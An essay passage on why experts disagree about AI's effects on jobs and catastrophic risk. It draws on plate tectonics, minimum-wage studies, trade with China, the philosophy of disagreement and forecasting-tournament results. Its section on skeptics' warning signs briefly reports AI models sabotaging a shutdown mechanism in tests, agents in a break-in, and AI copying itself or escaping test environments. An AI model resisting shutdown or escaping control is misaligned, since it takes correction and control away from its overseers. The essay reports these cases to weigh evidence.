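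But a model can only show that a mechanism is possible. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) produces lasting splits through a different mechanism, scientists' desire to agree with their peers. If that desire keeps a camp together, better evidence from trusted sources might not end the split, because members would still be reluctant to disagree with their colleagues in public.

Distrust can also be justified. In 1954 the heads of the big American tobacco companies created a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall simulate only honest scientists, so in their model distrust does harm without protecting anyone. They suggest doubting sources whose results persistently differ from most others, rather than sources one disagrees with. That seems like good advice when there are many independent sources, but in a field with two camps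 it mostly favors the larger one.

### When a star scientist dies

People who disagree with a field's leaders may never join it. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea. It studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died while still doing research, and compared their subfields with similar ones that had not lost a leading scientist.

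After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. The outsiders' increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations, and the number of their least-cited papers did not rise. Many of these outsiders came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

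Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. In some subfields, however, the stars' surviving collaborators did have that control, and fewer newcomers entered.

This is strong evidence that prominent people affect who works on a subject, but it doesn't show that the stars were wrong, since citations measure influence rather than truth. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. If something similar happens in AI safety, researchers who think the field's leaders are wrong may work on something else instead of writing a rebuttal. Agreement among those who stay would then overstate agreement among everyone who has considered the question.

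### Training and self-selection

Economists learn to ask what happens once everyone has adjusted to a change, which they call equilibrium reasoning. If machines displace workers, wages may fall until employers find it worthwhile to hire those workers for other jobs. An economist who has reasoned this way for years may think lasting mass unemployment needs a special explanation, such as wages that can't fall far enough.

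In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists, superforecasters and the public made similar forecasts for labor force participation, which suggests that this training doesn't make economists more optimistic about jobs than everyone else. Training may better explain why economists expect less economic growth from rapid AI progress than AI experts do, but the AI experts may instead know more about the technology or be more enthusiastic about it. Training can't easily explain why economists who studied the same models disagree with each other.

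The case for self-selection is stronger in the AI risk debate. Borjas and Breznau note that research on a policy may attract people who care a lot about its consequences, and the same is probably true of research on a possible catastrophe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science students are worried about AI. A fifth of the worried students go into AI safety, but only 1% of the others do. The field gets 20 worried people and 9 who aren't, so 69% of its new researchers are worried, compared with 10% of the students, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

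Self-selection could account for much of the difference between safety researchers and academics in Field's survey. The students who went into safety research because they were worried may still have had good reasons, perhaps because they had read the arguments more carefully than their classmates. A study could separate the views people brought to the field from what they learned there by asking for their estimates before they entered and again several years later, even if they had since left.

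### Money

AI companies' interests don't all favor the same opinion. Companies benefit if customers think their products can replace expensive workers, and also if regulators think those products are safe. A cynic can call Amodei's warnings of mass unemployment advertising, but could also have called it an attempt to avoid regulation if he had said that jobs were secure. Since self-interest could explain either statement, it gives little reason to think his warnings are insincere.

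Critics have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and their institute relies on donors who share their concerns. LeCun's company will find it easier to raise money if investors think today's language models are a dead end. But he was already criticizing those models when he worked for Meta, which was building them. People often choose employers and causes that suit their beliefs, so a match between someone's opinions and their income doesn't show that the income shaped the opinions.

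Google sells AI, so it benefits if people blame something else for the shortage of jobs for young workers. Economists at Google blamed interest rates. But others could check their claim, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, the gap barely changed. Pointing out who employed the economists would not have revealed this, and it would have been a poor reason to ignore their evidence on when job postings began to fall.

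### A belief's cause and its truth

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Suppose Iris believes that sugar damages teeth only because her mother, a dentist, told her so when she was a child. With different parents, she might never have thought about it, but sugar would still damage teeth.

The cause of a belief does matter when you rely on someone's word. Testimony has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. If a company would call its model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is only about 1.06, so the announcement should barely change your belief. Nor is it evidence that the model is dangerous, because the company would probably have said the same thing about a safe one.

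The same reasoning applies to the worried students. If 10% of students would worry whether or not AI was dangerous, the 69% among new safety researchers is not evidence either way. If more students would worry if the danger were real, the figure is some evidence, but weaker than it looks, because self-selection would turn a small minority of students into a majority of new safety researchers. The same goes for a group of skeptics who came together because they were already skeptical.

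A person's motives matter less when you can check their argument yourself. Ricardo had made a fortune in finance, but anyone can add up his figures for wages and profits. Economists with access to payroll data can reanalyze it without trusting the people who analyzed it first. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as 20% or 0.12%, are harder to check because they depend largely on personal judgment. So learning that someone's training or friends would have led them to the same estimate anyway should reduce your trust in it more than it would reduce your trust in a published calculation.

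## What kinds of evidence have changed experts' minds?

Whole professions have sometimes changed their minds within a few years, usually when evidence contradicted a specific claim experts had made and those experts could check the evidence themselves. The debates over jobs and AI risk have produced some evidence like this, but it is mostly about what AI can do, not what will happen as a result.

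### Stripes on the sea floor

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea for about fifty years. They thought animals could have crossed the ocean on land bridges that had since sunk, and Wegener had no plausible explanation of how a continent could push through solid rock.

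In the early 1960s the geologist Harry Hess suggested that the sea floor moves, because new rock forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outward. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews saw in 1963 how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and rock records the direction of the field as it cools. If Hess was right, the sea floor should have magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge, in mirror image.

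The theory also predicted the width of the stripes. Lava on land shows that the last reversal happened about 780,000 years ago. If the seafloor moves away from a ridge at 4.5 centimeters a year, the edge of the first stripe should be about 35 kilometers from the ridge.

In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic measurements from a ship that had crossed a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes on the two sides of the ridge matched for hundreds of kilometers and fit the dates of magnetic reversals found in rocks on land. Pitman and Heirtzler worked at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, where many senior scientists had opposed continental drift. A year later their colleague Lynn Sykes found that the rock along breaks in the ridges slips in the direction the new theory predicted, opposite to the one older theories implied. By the end of the decade most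 geologists had accepted plate tectonics, although the eminent geophysicist Harold Jeffreys never did.

Anyone who believed in land bridges could explain Wegener's fossils, so for them the likelihood ratio was close to 1. But no rival theory gave a reason to expect mirror-image stripes with those widths. Skeptics could also look for the stripes in other oceans, and they kept finding them.

### A higher minimum wage in New Jersey

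Economists have had more trouble settling whether minimum wages destroy jobs. Around 1990, most thought they did but expected the effect to be small. According to IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages*, the consensus was that a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduces young people's employment by 1% to 3%.

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. This was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that happens to create comparable groups. For *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1993) surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the change. Employment at the New Jersey restaurants grew by 13% relative to those in Pennsylvania. Within New Jersey, restaurants that already paid well grew at the same rate as those in Pennsylvania, while restaurants that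 had to raise wages added staff, so a difference between the two states' economies could not easily explain the result.

David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from 230 restaurants for *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* and found a relative fall in employment of about 4.6% in New Jersey. Changes in employment varied three times as much in Card and Krueger's telephone data as in the payroll records, which suggests that many of the telephone answers were inaccurate. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) replied that the disagreement came from a few restaurants that shared an owner. After adjusting for how often restaurants reported their data, they found no difference between the states in the growth of hours worked.

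This claim was weaker than the claim of a 13% increase, and it is the one that lasted. Card shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The effect of increasing the minimum wage* (2021) describes employment in New Jersey as unaffected.

Surveys of American economists have repeatedly asked whether a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. Econlib (2009) gives the result for 1976, and the blogger hellopatrick, in *Minimum wage Surveys of economists*, gives the later ones:

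| Year | Agree | Agree with provisos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | | | 90% |
| 1990 | 62.4% | 19.5% | 81.9% |
| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 73.5% |

The researchers who ran the 2000 survey thought Card and Krueger's work and the debate that followed had probably caused the fall in agreement since 1990. Agreement seems to have started falling before their study came out, but the comparison with the 1976 survey is rough because it used a different sampling method. Much of the change in the 1990s was from plain agreement to agreement with provisos. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) found only moderate agreement in the latest survey, meaning the answers met just one of the paper's three tests for a consensus.

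So the evidence made many economists less sure but did not persuade most of them of the opposite. In a panel of prominent economists, 26% expected a $15 federal minimum wage to substantially reduce low-wage employment and 24% disagreed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*. Most of the rest were uncertain. In a later poll that left out the word "substantially" and asked about "many states", 45% agreed and 14% disagreed, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group.

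### Why the minimum wage dispute continues

Researchers now study many minimum wage increases at once, but they still disagree about how the increases affect employment. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) reviews the newer studies and concludes that the best methods show very little effect. *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) applies the same kind of method to the same data and generally finds job losses.

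One reason is that an influential study of 138 state minimum wage increases divided the number of jobs by the population. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 adults and 600,000 jobs. After a minimum wage increase, it has 990,000 adults and 594,000 jobs. It has lost 6,000 jobs, but there are still 60 jobs for every 100 adults. This ratio is the better measure if the 10,000 people left for unrelated reasons, but it misses those losses if they left because the higher minimum wage had cost them their jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find that population tends to fall after minimum wage increases, but that alone doesn't show why people left.

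The estimates are also imprecise. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote two estimates for restaurants from Dube and Lindner. When the minimum wage raises restaurant pay by 1%, the newer method gives a 0.03% fall in employment, with a margin of error from a 0.32% fall to a 0.26% rise. An older method gives a 0.52% fall, with a margin of error from a 1.21% fall to a 0.17% rise. An economist could accept both results and still believe either that the minimum wage has no effect on employment or that it has a modest one.

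Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, point out that economists disagree even about what the research as a whole has found. Card, who challenged the old view, later stayed away from the subject, partly because it "cost me a lot of friends", according to Noahpinion's *Why $15 minimum wage is pretty safe*.

### Trade with China

Economists changed their minds more decisively about how import competition affects workers. In the 1990s, most of them expected displaced factory workers to find other jobs or move to places that had them. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this by comparing 722 local labor markets in the United States, some of which specialized in goods that China was starting to export, such as furniture.

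A fall in American demand for furniture could also have hurt the furniture towns. To rule this out, the researchers looked at which Chinese imports were growing in eight other rich countries, where American demand should matter much less. They estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. In a later review, they found that wages and employment in the affected places stayed low for at least a decade.

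The economist Paul Krugman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on trade, conceded in 2019 that he and others had paid too little attention to particular industries and towns. Like the regional studies of robots, this research on trade doesn't show how much the whole country gained or lost. But the belief that people would soon move or find new work was specific enough to test, and the effects were large enough to show that it was wrong.

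Economists did not turn against trade as a result. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez found strong agreement, almost identical in 2011 and 2020, that tariffs and quotas usually reduce economic welfare. Economists even became less worried about trade deficits. They corrected their view of how workers adjust but kept the rest of their theory, which is probably easier than giving up a whole worldview.

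### Opponents who ran studies together

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising once they earn about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth analyzed reports that more than 33,000 working Americans made on their phones, and found that happiness keeps rising above that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

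Their 2023 joint paper found that happiness does level off at an income of around $100,000, but only among roughly the least happy fifth of the sample. For everyone else it keeps rising. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people gave the happy answer, so the results could distinguish unhappy people from the rest but not fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had missed the leveling off because he looked at averages.

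A larger study, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in networks at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before independent laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures.

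If the first theory was right, areas at the back of the brain should have stayed synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. If the second was right, the front should have shown a burst of activity when the picture disappeared. The researchers did not clearly find either result, although some of each theory's other predictions were correct. The theories' main supporters did not abandon them.

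The happiness researchers succeeded partly because they disagreed about a pattern in data they could both examine, and each turned out to be partly right. The consciousness theories needed extra assumptions to predict anything about a brain scan, so when a prediction failed, supporters could blame the assumptions instead of the theory. Fixing predictions in advance stops people from claiming afterward that they expected the result, but it doesn't force them to give up their theory.

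The 2023 collaboration on AI risk was more like the consciousness study than the happiness study, because its participants had no data set that could show what AI will do by 2100.

### What has moved people on AI

Some economists now take AI's threat to jobs more seriously, and those who explain why mostly mention the technology rather than employment figures. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes several. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was skeptical when ChatGPT came out but changed his mind in late 2024, after OpenAI released a model that could work through problems step by step. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution tried the newer tools and realized she no longer needed students or recent graduates for basic research.

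Most of the economists in the article still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania thought it had not done so yet, but said "I think it's coming". Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, objected that the debate focuses too much on what the technology can do. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have switched to computers.

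These are a journalist's examples, so they don't show how many economists have changed their minds. Economists also spend their days reading, writing and programming, which current AI does unusually well, so seeing it do their own work may lead them to overestimate how easily it could do a plumber's.

LEAP gives a better measure of how far opinions have moved, because it put the same question to the same people twice. Panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale of technologies that runs up to 10. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

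| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome in 2025, and level 8 by 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved further up and 11% moved further down. The 74% figure makes opinion look more stable than it was, because someone could go from credit cards to electricity and still count as staying within one level.

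The survey doesn't show what caused the change, but AI was improving quickly at the time. METR measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By the time the survey closed three weeks later, METR had reported 3.1 hours for a new model.

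Experts can agree about how much AI will change the world and still disagree about how dangerous it is, since a technology as important as agriculture could be good or bad. The two groups in the 2023 study already agreed that AI would become very capable but disagreed about the risk of catastrophe.

### The skeptics' warning signs, three years later

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the skeptics in the 2023 study how various events by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk, which had a median of about 0.1%. These events would have worried them most, apart from the last, which they thought less alarming:

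| Event by 2030 | Median skeptic's chance of the event | Median estimate of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills people in two separate events, with a higher death toll the second time | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% |
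| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% |

No AI is known to have decided an election on its own or killed large numbers of people in escalating disasters. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 comes closest to the second row, but that row also requires testers to conclude that AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Someone could argue that the agents behind the break-in were seeking power, but an incident like the one in the last row would have raised the median skeptic's estimate to only 0.2%.

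Weaker demonstrations have been more common. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in artificial tests. Participants in the 2023 study had considered how they would respond to four similar, peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence, such as AI trying to stay switched on. The median member of either group would have changed their estimate little, if at all. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and a skeptic wrote that they would only mean people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. That reason now looks weak, since companies have let AI agents act on their own.

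Advances in mathematics were not a useful crux either. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel math problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't. A skeptic could therefore see AI make great progress in mathematics and keep the same view of the danger without contradiction.

There seems to be no published follow-up with the same 11 skeptics, so it is unclear whether they have changed their estimates. Among other skeptics, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded some points after the 2026 incidents, while LeCun conceded none.

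Part of the concerned group's best crux, whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their estimates, can also be checked. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, are still among the most worried people in the field. Unless one of them changes his mind, the other three would all have to halve their estimates for the condition to be met. The median concerned participant said their own estimate would rise from 25% to about 32% if it was not met.

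### Ranking the evidence

The following ranking of what has worked is a judgment based on these few cases, most of which are famous because somebody changed their mind. Another set of cases might change the order.

Direct demonstrations have changed minds quickly, including those of economists who had ignored years of predictions about AI. People find it hard to keep denying that a machine can do something after watching it do it. But a demonstration shows only what is possible. If an AI breaks out of one test environment, we know that such escapes can happen, but not whether they will become common or catastrophic.

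Predictions fixed in advance persuaded almost all geologists, a more complete change than any demonstration of AI has produced. They did so only because the rival theories predicted different things and left little room to explain away failed predictions. The consciousness theories left more room to do that. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate so far, so neither group has much reason to defer to the other.

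Natural experiments have changed many economists' minds, though slowly and often only from confidence to doubt. They are most convincing when the effect is large, as it was in towns that competed with Chinese factories. When the effect is small, as with the minimum wage, whether a study finds it can depend on which reasonable method the researchers choose.

Theoretical arguments have less often changed the minds of people who started out opposed to them. In 2023, eight weeks of discussing such arguments barely changed the skeptics' views. But thinking an argument through changed Ricardo's mind about machines and Cunningham's about the economic effects of AI. Arguments also give people a reason to look for evidence, as Hess's idea did for Vine and Matthews.

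Surveys of peers rank last, even though both groups in 2023 chose their peers' opinions as their best crux. Participants in the 2022 tournament saw each other's forecasts and still ended far apart. People may be right that a trusted colleague's change of mind would move them, but that colleague would usually need some other kind of evidence to change first.

### What would count for each camp

Optimists about jobs already accept that AI can displace some workers, so more cases of displacement should not change their views much. They should become less confident if workers' total pay falls for several years in a growing economy and machines also do most of the new kinds of work. Pessimists should become less confident if most businesses hand whole jobs to AI and total pay keeps rising. Both tests require good data on how businesses use AI, because otherwise either side can blame slow adoption.

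In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A similar order could provide a natural experiment if it lasted a year or more and covered every comparable model. Economists could then check whether firms that lost access hired more junior staff than similar firms that kept it. This would avoid the problem that growing firms may adopt AI sooner, though it would measure only the early effects.

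By their own answers, the median skeptic about AI risk would multiply their odds of catastrophe by about ten if AI systems outside the laboratory copied themselves, gained resources and survived a serious attempt to shut them down. They would do the same if an AI swayed an election on its own initiative. If the two findings were independent evidence, together they would raise a 0.1% estimate to about 9%. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because the same ability could explain both.

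A smaller disaster might come sooner. LEAP's median expert and superforecaster forecasts together imply roughly a 15% to 18% chance that by 2031 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an event should worry skeptics more if the AI got around the best available safeguards than if somebody had forgotten to install any.

Evidence that people can reliably control what an AI does would reassure the concerned group most. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2% if a theoretical solution to alignment convinced experts the participant had chosen. The estimate would fall to 8% if someone built a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and still did well at a wide range of other tasks. The developers would have to support that claim with both theoretical reasoning and tests in which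 people tried to trick the model. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance by 2030. The median skeptic gave it 5% and would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe if it happened.

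## How can an outsider judge which experts deserve more weight?

Most people who have to take a view on AI can't check the technical arguments themselves, so they must decide whom to believe. A record of correct predictions is probably the best guide. Experts have so far predicted the speed of AI progress better than superforecasters have. But nobody's record shows who is right about an AI catastrophe or about jobs in 2050.

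### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. He lists five things to look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and standing among colleagues, their interests and biases, and their past record.

He also distinguishes experts who know the right answers to a field's main questions from those who only know the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. The leading figures in both debates know the evidence, but they can't all know the answers, because they disagree about them.

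A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can watch how experts respond to objections. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other repeatedly doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating.

This works fairly well for the evidence on AI and jobs. Even someone who knows no statistics can see that Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered the interest-rate explanation for the fall in young people's employment much better than the one about education. It works less well for AI risk, where both sides have an answer to nearly everything and the participants in the 2023 study could summarize each other's arguments well. Answers about 2100 are also easy to give, because no data can show they are wrong.

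Credentials are even less help in choosing between experts. Hinton and Bengio are worried about AI risk, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't. Goldman treats a degree or professional accreditation as a form of agreement from other experts, who certify that someone has mastered their field's basic methods and facts. No field has established how to predict whether AI will destroy humanity or make most workers unnecessary, so no degree certifies that anyone can do it. Credentials still help rule out people who know little about AI or economics.

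Evidence of experts' interests is most helpful when only one side has them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A gap that large is a good reason to be wary of a company's favorable report, although companies may sponsor research mainly on drugs that already look promising.

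Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are. Both debates fit this description, since AI companies and their critics all have something to gain. An outsider can give more weight to statements that don't help the speaker's own side. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they had underestimated some risks is more informative than another restatement of their view would have been. The same would be true if a safety researcher announced a lower estimate of the risk.

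A bias that affects a whole field is harder to spot, because asking more people in the field won't reveal it. Goldman suggests, for example, that researchers competing for funds might habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders.

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of all. Outsiders can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves, because some questions become easy with time. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, few people in 2022 could have said when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, but in July 2025 they could read in the news that one had.

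Economists have fewer results of this kind on AI and jobs. As a profession, they were wrong about how quickly workers would recover from Chinese competition, which is a reason to be cautious when they say that displaced workers will soon find other work. But the 1966 commission predicted the following decade much better than people who expected mass unemployment. Most of today's forecasts about AI and the economy are for 2030 or later, so there has been little chance to check them.

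*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability will help them much more. That seems right about AI risk, where four of the five kinds of evidence barely distinguish the two sides, though the fifth at least provides some numbers.

### Should people who disagree meet in the middle?

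Philosophers have mostly asked how the experts themselves should respond to disagreement. They call two people peers on a question if the two are equally intelligent, careful and honest. Kelly (2006) also requires peers to have seen the same evidence and arguments.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. This is a conciliatory view, meaning that people should move their beliefs toward those of a peer who disagrees with them.

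Christensen objects to calling both opinions reasonable and leaving it there, though that might seem more tolerant. In Christensen's example, two doctors have studied the same patient. One thinks there is a 65% chance that theory A explains the symptoms and a 35% chance that theory B does, while the other reverses those numbers. The treatment for A is excruciating. It would be strange for the first doctor to say that the colleague's estimate has just as much support, and then order the painful treatment anyway.

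*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) gives a more formal argument for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend, whom you initially consider equally good at judging horse races, judge a long series of them and never find out who won. If you gave yourself a 70% chance of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would believe you had been right in about 70 of them. You would conclude that you are the better judge, even though you had never checked a result.

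Elga thinks thoughtful people can accept this without giving up their opinions on almost everything controversial, because people on opposite sides of such questions rarely consider each other peers. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment and how important rights are. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to get that question wrong too.

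Worried researchers and skeptics are in much the same position as Ann and Beth. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve, whether it will have goals of its own and whether people could switch it off, so each side can cite these disagreements as a reason to discount the other's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This reasoning describes well how the camps think, but it is a poor defense of either because both can use it equally well. If Ann set aside all the related questions, she might have no reason left to think herself more reliable than Beth.

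Others take a steadfast view, on which it can be reasonable to keep your opinion, or most of it, when a peer disagrees. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people whose shared evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim. One is 20% confident and the other 80%. If they meet in the middle at 50%, the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it, and the evidence no longer matters. In another of his examples, the evidence supports 30%, but one person is 70% confident and the other 90%. On Elga's view, once they compare notes and settle on 80%, that is the reasonable level of confidence for both, although neither had a good reason for anything close to it.

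Kelly argues instead that both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it count. That seems right in principle, but people who have misread the evidence usually feel as sure of themselves as people who haven't, so his advice is hard to follow for anyone in the disagreement.

An outsider who can't assess the evidence has no judgment of their own to defend when experts disagree. Kelly accepts that a third person who can't see the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%, can reasonably settle on 50%. Most of the philosophers' dispute therefore doesn't matter to the outsider, for whom the important question is whether the two experts deserve equal trust.

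Elga's rule also covers advisors who aren't peers, so an outsider can use it. Before hearing anyone's conclusion, you estimate how likely each person is to be right if they disagree. If you know a friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might give yourself an 80% chance of being right in an argument on a hot day. Under this rule, you can't trust the friend less just because you dislike the answer. For someone following the AI debate, this means deciding how much to trust superforecasters and AI researchers before looking at who is worried.

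Elga allows you to dismiss answers that are obviously crazy. If you calculate $28 each for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can be fairly sure that your friend is wrong, because you know from experience that restaurant bills that look crazy usually are. You have less reason to dismiss Yampolskiy's 99% or the skeptics' 0.12% this way, because people's sense of what is crazy has a poor record in AI. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave an AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

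### What the first 38 answers show

That forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to the scores that AI actually reached on three tests:

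| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |

Both groups expected slower progress, and even the experts gave each result less than even odds. But the experts were less surprised, and Bayes's rule shows how much more an outsider should trust them as a result. Suppose the outsider is sure that one of the two groups is the right guide to AI progress, and in 2022 gives each a 50% chance, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the three results are independent evidence, the outsider can multiply the ratios:

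*1 × 2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 ≈ 17*

Odds of 17 to 1 give the experts a weight of about 95%.

This is too much weight, because the results aren't independent. All three tests measure what language models can do, and someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all three wrong for the same reason. If the three results count as only one piece of evidence, the experts' weight is between 68% and 78%, depending on which test the outsider uses. The right figure is between that range and 95%, probably closer to the range. Treating the Olympiad result as independent too would make the mistake worse. The experts gave that result a probability of 8.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3%, and multiplying by this ratio as well would take the experts' weight above 98%.

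Experts' forecasts were less accurate than superforecasters' when technology progressed more slowly than expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

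Specialists in climate technology and specialists in AI are different people, so this doesn't count directly against the AI experts. But it suggests that the AI experts may have succeeded because specialists usually expect their own technology to advance faster than generalists do, and AI did advance fast. An outsider who finds this plausible should give the AI experts a little less credit for the tests.

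Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

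We learn little about who is the better forecaster when unlikely events don't happen, so a year without an AI catastrophe barely changes the odds of which expert is right. If one forecaster gives each of ten independent disasters a 10% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens, someone who had trusted both equally would still give the more worried forecaster 28% of the weight.

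Experts and superforecasters in the tournament knew something the public didn't, even if a simple rule would have done as well. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that about 97% of participants would be expected to beat. This result answers Mizrahi's claim in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments. Mizrahi also argues that experts are prone to much the same biases as novices.

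### From test scores to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who had been more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

An outsider therefore can't yet pick a side on AI risk by checking who has been right so far. But this doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right, or that past accuracy will never help. A real connection between skill at short-range and long-range forecasting could easily have gone unnoticed, because there were only 38 questions, the participants were all fairly similar in accuracy, and people who disagree about 2100 often expect much the same thing in the next two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending the use of track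 records to such distant questions as an open problem.

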